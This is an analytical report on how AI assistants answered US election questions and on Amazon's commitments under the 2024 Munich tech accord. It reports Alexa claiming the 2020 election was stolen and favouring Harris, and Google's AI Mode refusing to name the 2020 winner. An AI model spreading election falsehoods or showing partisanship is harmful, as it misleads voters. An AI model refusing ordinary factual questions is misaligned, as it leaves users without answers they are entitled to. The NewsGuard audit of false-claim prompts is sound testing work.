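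Google has since taken a middle course on practical matters. Democracy Works collects information on polling places, early voting and ballot drop-off sites from election officials. Its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) announced that this information would appear in Google's AI products, including AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search.

On 27 October 2026, a week before those midterms, a user of the social network Bluesky nonetheless posted a screenshot of AI Mode declining to say who had won the 2020 election. The next day Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that Google's separate Gemini app named Biden. Others found that AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. The writer Charles C. Mann asked it about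 2020 and 2024 a minute apart, changing only the year in his question. One critic accused Google of political intervention, and Google's use of President Trump's new place names on its maps added to that suspicion.

Google said its systems verify election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones. In a statement quoted in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026), the company said there was "a technical gap with 2020" that also affected the 2022 Senate races. The 2020 election, then six years old, may have been too old for the news check and too recent for the historical one. AI Mode was again naming Biden as the winner by the evening of 28 October.

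In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, the journalist Parker Molloy (2026) thought this explanation was plausible but that outsiders could not confirm it. She guessed that the verification step had failed and that AI Mode refused when it could not check its answer. She noted that reporters connecting from Canada, Taiwan and elsewhere had received direct answers. Google did not explain the difference. A check that ran only for users in the United States would account for it, but Google did not say it had one.

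If Google's account is right, AI Mode failed more safely than Alexa had in 2023, because it withheld a true answer instead of giving a false one. The refusal still caused an uproar because it was selective, like Alexa's refusal to discuss Trump while it praised Harris. A company can call it a policy to decline every election question, but refusing to name the winner only for 2020 looks like a judgment on that election, whatever the cause.

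### What is known about Alexa+

The evidence so far concerns the older Alexa. In 2025 Amazon began releasing Alexa+, which uses large language models throughout, and by October 2026 it was free to all Amazon Prime subscribers, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Grant Berry, a linguist who used to work on Alexa, had told the Post that conversational AI has "a totally different architecture" and that Amazon would have to rebuild the inside of the product to adopt it. Repairs to the old assistant are therefore weak evidence of how the new one behaves.

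The closest available test is encouraging. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested Alexa+, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live on 20 false claims, five of them about US politics. It raised each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for a script presenting it as fact. Alexa+ repeated none of the claims in 60 attempts, while ChatGPT repeated 13 and Gemini 14.

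Most of that gap came from the requests for scripts. On neutral questions, the kind an ordinary listener asks, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on only 5 percent of claims, or one in 20, according to figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. Only five of the neutral questions were about US politics, and an assistant that got one such question in ten wrong would still have a 59 percent chance of answering all five correctly.

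Blachez and colleagues also counted a refusal as a success, the same as a correction. They say Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, but not how often, so the result doesn't show whether Amazon has moved from blocking answers to giving them. Amazon told them that Alexa+ draws on outlets including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers, and has "comprehensive guardrails". The audit could not separate the effects of the sources and the guardrails. The older Alexa misused Reuters in June 2024, which is a reason not to credit the sources alone.

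No one appears to have published a test of Alexa+ on who won the 2020 election, whether it was stolen, or when and where to vote. Forum AI's study did not include Alexa+, and neither did NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 other chatbots in May. Anyone with an Echo speaker could ask Alexa+ the Post's 2023 questions in a dozen wordings and publish the answers.

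## Whether the Munich accord covered answers like these

On 16 February 2024, four months after the report on Alexa's stolen-election answers, Amazon and 19 other technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference (AI Elections Accord, 2024). Its commitments dealt mainly with faked recordings and images. On its natural reading, the accord did not cover a voice assistant's claim that the 2020 election was stolen, although it is less clear whether it covered wrong answers about how to vote.

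### What Amazon signed

The accord is a voluntary pledge with eight commitments that ran "through 2024". The companies said they would develop ways to identify AI-generated media, assess their models for risks, look for deceptive election content on their platforms and respond to it. They also promised to share methods with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and help educate voters.

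The immediate worry behind the accord was faked recordings. Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, described two recent cases. In New Hampshire, an apparent AI imitation of President Biden's voice had discouraged Democrats from voting in the January primary. In Slovakia, apparently AI-generated audio purported to show a leading candidate claiming to rig the September 2023 vote. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that companies had to act together because such content moves quickly between platforms. That is a good reason for a joint pledge on fake videos, but it applies less to Alexa's answers, which are usually heard only by people in the room.

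Much of the accord's wording is weak. The companies committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" labels for AI-generated media, in line with their own policies. Bond noted that the accord specified no enforcement and mostly listed work already under way. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

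The accord also applies only to content that people create with large public platforms or open AI models, or distribute on large social or publishing platforms. It excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Alexa, a consumer product with tens of millions of users, could plausibly count as a large public platform. It is less clear whether its answers are the kind of content the accord covers.

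### Three test cases

The commitments depend on a defined term, "Deceptive AI Election Content". It means "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that do one of two things:

- **Fake a person:** they "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election.
- **Misinform voters about voting:** they give false information about when, where and how people can lawfully vote.

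The accord plainly covers convincing AI-generated audio that fakes a candidate's voice, such as a recording made with a public voice-cloning tool in which a candidate appears to quit the race. The company behind the tool would have promised to take precautions against such recordings, and any signatory hosting them on its platform would have promised to look for them and respond.

If Alexa told a voter that the polls close at nine when they close at eight, the accord's definition could cover the answer, which would be machine-generated audio giving false information about when to vote. The error could count even if no one meant to deceive, because the definition applies the word "deceptively" to faking a person and not to misinforming voters.

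There are also good arguments that the accord did not cover these answers. The defined term begins with "Deceptive", the accord's opening describes the danger as "intentional and undisclosed" content, and its goal on prevention refers to "deliberately" deceptive material. The word "convincing" suggests something that people could mistake for a real recording, but Alexa's listeners know they are talking to Alexa. If Alexa is reading out a sentence that a person wrote, only the voice is AI-generated. Google seems to have taken the narrower view. Its entry in the signatories' *Progress Update* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) described the defined content as "intentional, undisclosed, and deceptive".

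The definition also leaves out text. A chatbot that displayed the wrong poll closing time would fall outside it, though the voter would be just as likely to arrive late. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of recordings and pictures, not assistants that answer questions. Even if Alexa's spoken mistake did fit the definition, the promises to detect and respond to deceptive content would hardly apply, because they concern material hosted on a platform and "intended for public distribution". The promise to assess models for risks would be more relevant.

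Alexa's claim that the 2020 election was stolen fits neither part of the definition. It concerns a past result, doesn't tell anyone how to vote, and doesn't imitate anybody. The accord refers to media that "fake or alter" the "actions" of election officials, but it lists actions alongside appearance and voice. This suggests that it means doctored depictions of a person, not a claim that only implies officials stole the election. If an assertion were enough, almost any false statement about a candidate would become Deceptive AI Election Content once a synthetic voice read it aloud.

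Amazon had not yet signed the accord when Alexa's answers were reported in 2023, so those answers could not have broken it. Amazon still would not have broken the accord if Alexa had repeated them word for word in October 2024, after it had signed.

### The case for a broader reading

The best argument that the accord covered such answers comes from its statement of principles, in which the companies affirm that protecting "electoral integrity and public trust" is a shared responsibility and acknowledge that deceptive AI content is not the only threat to elections. An assistant that tells people the last election was stolen damages public trust whether or not it imitates anyone. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, used similarly broad language in the launch announcement, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024), saying the accord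 would help "protect the integrity of elections".

Some signatories later reported work on factual answers as part of their progress under the accord. In the AI Elections Accord update of September 2024, Google listed its restrictions on election questions in many of its consumer AI products. LG AI Research reported that its chatbot cited reliable sources and said this supported the accord's commitments. If Google and LG could count this work as progress, a critic could fairly ask why Amazon should not have to account for Alexa's answers.

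This argument works better as a criticism of Amazon than as a reading of what the company promised. The language about trust comes before the list of eight commitments, and every commitment except the promise to consult outside experts refers expressly to Deceptive AI Election Content. A company may report more than it promised, so Google's and LG's entries do not add to the other signatories' obligations. Amazon could have fallen short of the accord's stated purpose without breaking any of its specific terms.

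The same distinction applies to Alexa's praise of Kamala Harris in September 2024, while the accord was in force. The companies had acknowledged the importance of working "without partisan interests or favoritism towards individual candidates". In context, that passage is about how they would fight deceptive content, and does not promise that their products would treat candidates equally.

### What Amazon reported

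In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to all the signatories, including Amazon, to ask what each was doing to keep its promises (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). Amazon's reply emphasized images. The company had put an invisible watermark on pictures from its Titan Image Generator "to help reduce the spread of disinformation" (quoted in MeriTalk, 2024). According to the Brennan Center's summary of the reply, Amazon also offered a tool for checking the watermark, but it worked only on Titan images.

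Gizmodo reported that Amazon restricted Titan to customers of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. The accord excludes models intended mainly for business customers, so Titan's watermark may have gone beyond what Amazon had promised. The watermark could still be useful, since a business customer's images may reach the public.

The Brennan Center recorded that Amazon's reply cited policies against misinformation and against using AI for deception or impersonation, and that these extended to Alexa, AWS and the live-streaming service Twitch. Such policies generally regulate customers. The AWS policy, as published in AWS (2025), bars people from using its AI services for "intentional disinformation or deception". A later version of the Alexa policy, from Amazon (2026), forbids users to "intentionally deceive, mislead, or spread misinformation". It also includes a warning that Alexa "may get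 things wrong" and that users should not rely on it where a mistake could cause harm. A rule of this kind could apply to someone who knowingly fed Alexa a false answer, but it does not address cases where Alexa gives a false reply to a listener's honest question.

When Senator Mark Warner released the companies' replies in August 2024, he complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement", according to his office. He criticized the signatories in general and did not single out Amazon.

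Amazon submitted nothing for the September progress update. The Brennan Center then asked all the signatories for a further statement and invited them to address the commitments by number. Amazon (2025) replied by email on 28 January, 12 days after the deadline, and did not follow the numbering. It described security, watermarks on images and videos from its new Nova models, and tests for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. It did not mention Alexa or elections. The Brennan Center had asked in the same message about separate AI safety pledges that Amazon made at the White House in 2023, which may explain why Amazon focused on these topics. Amazon did list "veracity and robustness" among its principles for responsible AI, but did not explain how it applied them to any product's answers.

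### The Brennan Center's scores

In February 2025 the Brennan Center published ratings of all the signatories, by then 27, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025). It rated each company's statements in three rounds (the replies to Warner, the progress update and the emails), then took the best rating for each commitment. Amazon submitted nothing for the progress update, so its scores below cover only the other two rounds.

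| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Email of January 2025 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to reduce risks | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assess models | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | Met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Respond to deceptive content | Met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Work with other companies | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 6. Be transparent with the public | Not met | Not met | Not met |
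| 7. Consult outside experts | Met | Partly met | Met |
| 8. Raise public awareness | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The Brennan Center used a generous method to find that Amazon had met five of its eight commitments. It based three of those findings on Amazon's reply to Warner and two on Amazon's email. It gave Amazon full marks for assessing its models because the email described general tests of the Nova models. But the commitment was to assess the risks from deceptive election content, and Amazon did not say that it had tested Nova for those risks.

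The low scores also need careful interpretation, because *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) gave the same rating to a company that had not met a commitment and to one that had provided no information. Amazon did not address public awareness in either statement, so its score there doesn't establish that it did nothing. Silence is more damaging on transparency, because that commitment was to tell the public how the company dealt with deceptive content. Klobuchar and Morelle had asked Amazon for a stated policy on election misinformation before the accord existed.

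The ratings also don't measure whether Alexa's answers were accurate. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' written claims as truthful without checking them against outside information, and its researchers did not ask Alexa questions. Amazon could therefore score well for detecting and responding to deceptive content while journalists and users were finding Alexa's mistakes. The Brennan Center recommended that future accords set standards for evidence and that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. An auditor of a voice assistant would also need to test its answers.

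### Did the 2023 answers influence Amazon's commitments?

Neither the accord nor the launch announcement refers to the stolen-election answers, though the timing might suggest a connection with the Post's report. Amazon did not mention the answers in its email either. Zapolsky said only that the accord "complements our existing efforts" to build reliable, secure and safe AI.

Alexa's answers are unlikely to have strongly influenced the accord, given its content. All the companies signed the same text, which concentrates on imitation, watermarks and the spread of fake media. It doesn't include even a promise about the accuracy of factual answers, which one would expect if Amazon had wanted it to address Alexa's choice of sources. The embarrassment may still have made Amazon's executives more willing to sign an election pledge, but there is no evidence for this.

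The episode can therefore be compared with the accord, but it has not been shown to have caused it. Even if Alexa now answered the 2023 questions correctly, that would not show that the accord had worked, because Amazon had already blocked some answers and added a language model to Alexa before going to Munich.

### Warner's letters before the 2026 midterms

On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote to technology companies again, this time about the November midterm elections. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) names 17 recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not Amazon or Twitch. Warner did not explain his selection. He also wrote to companies that had not signed the accord, such as Reddit and Midjourney, so he was not simply following up with signatories. It is unclear why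 he would leave out Amazon, which makes video-generating models and owns a large streaming platform, when writing about manipulated media.

Warner (2026) sent every company the same requests. He asked developers of AI models and editing software to attach records of origin to the media their products create, share their detection methods and warn victims of impersonation. He asked social media companies to screen uploads and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. None of his requests concerned the accuracy of an assistant's answers about elections. He called voluntary efforts such as the Munich accord "imperfect" but counted them among the few meaningful protections available before the midterms, though the accord's commitments had run only through 2024.

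Warner did not write to Amazon, so his letters do not show whether the company made new election commitments for 2026. The Alexa policy that Amazon updated that January contains none.
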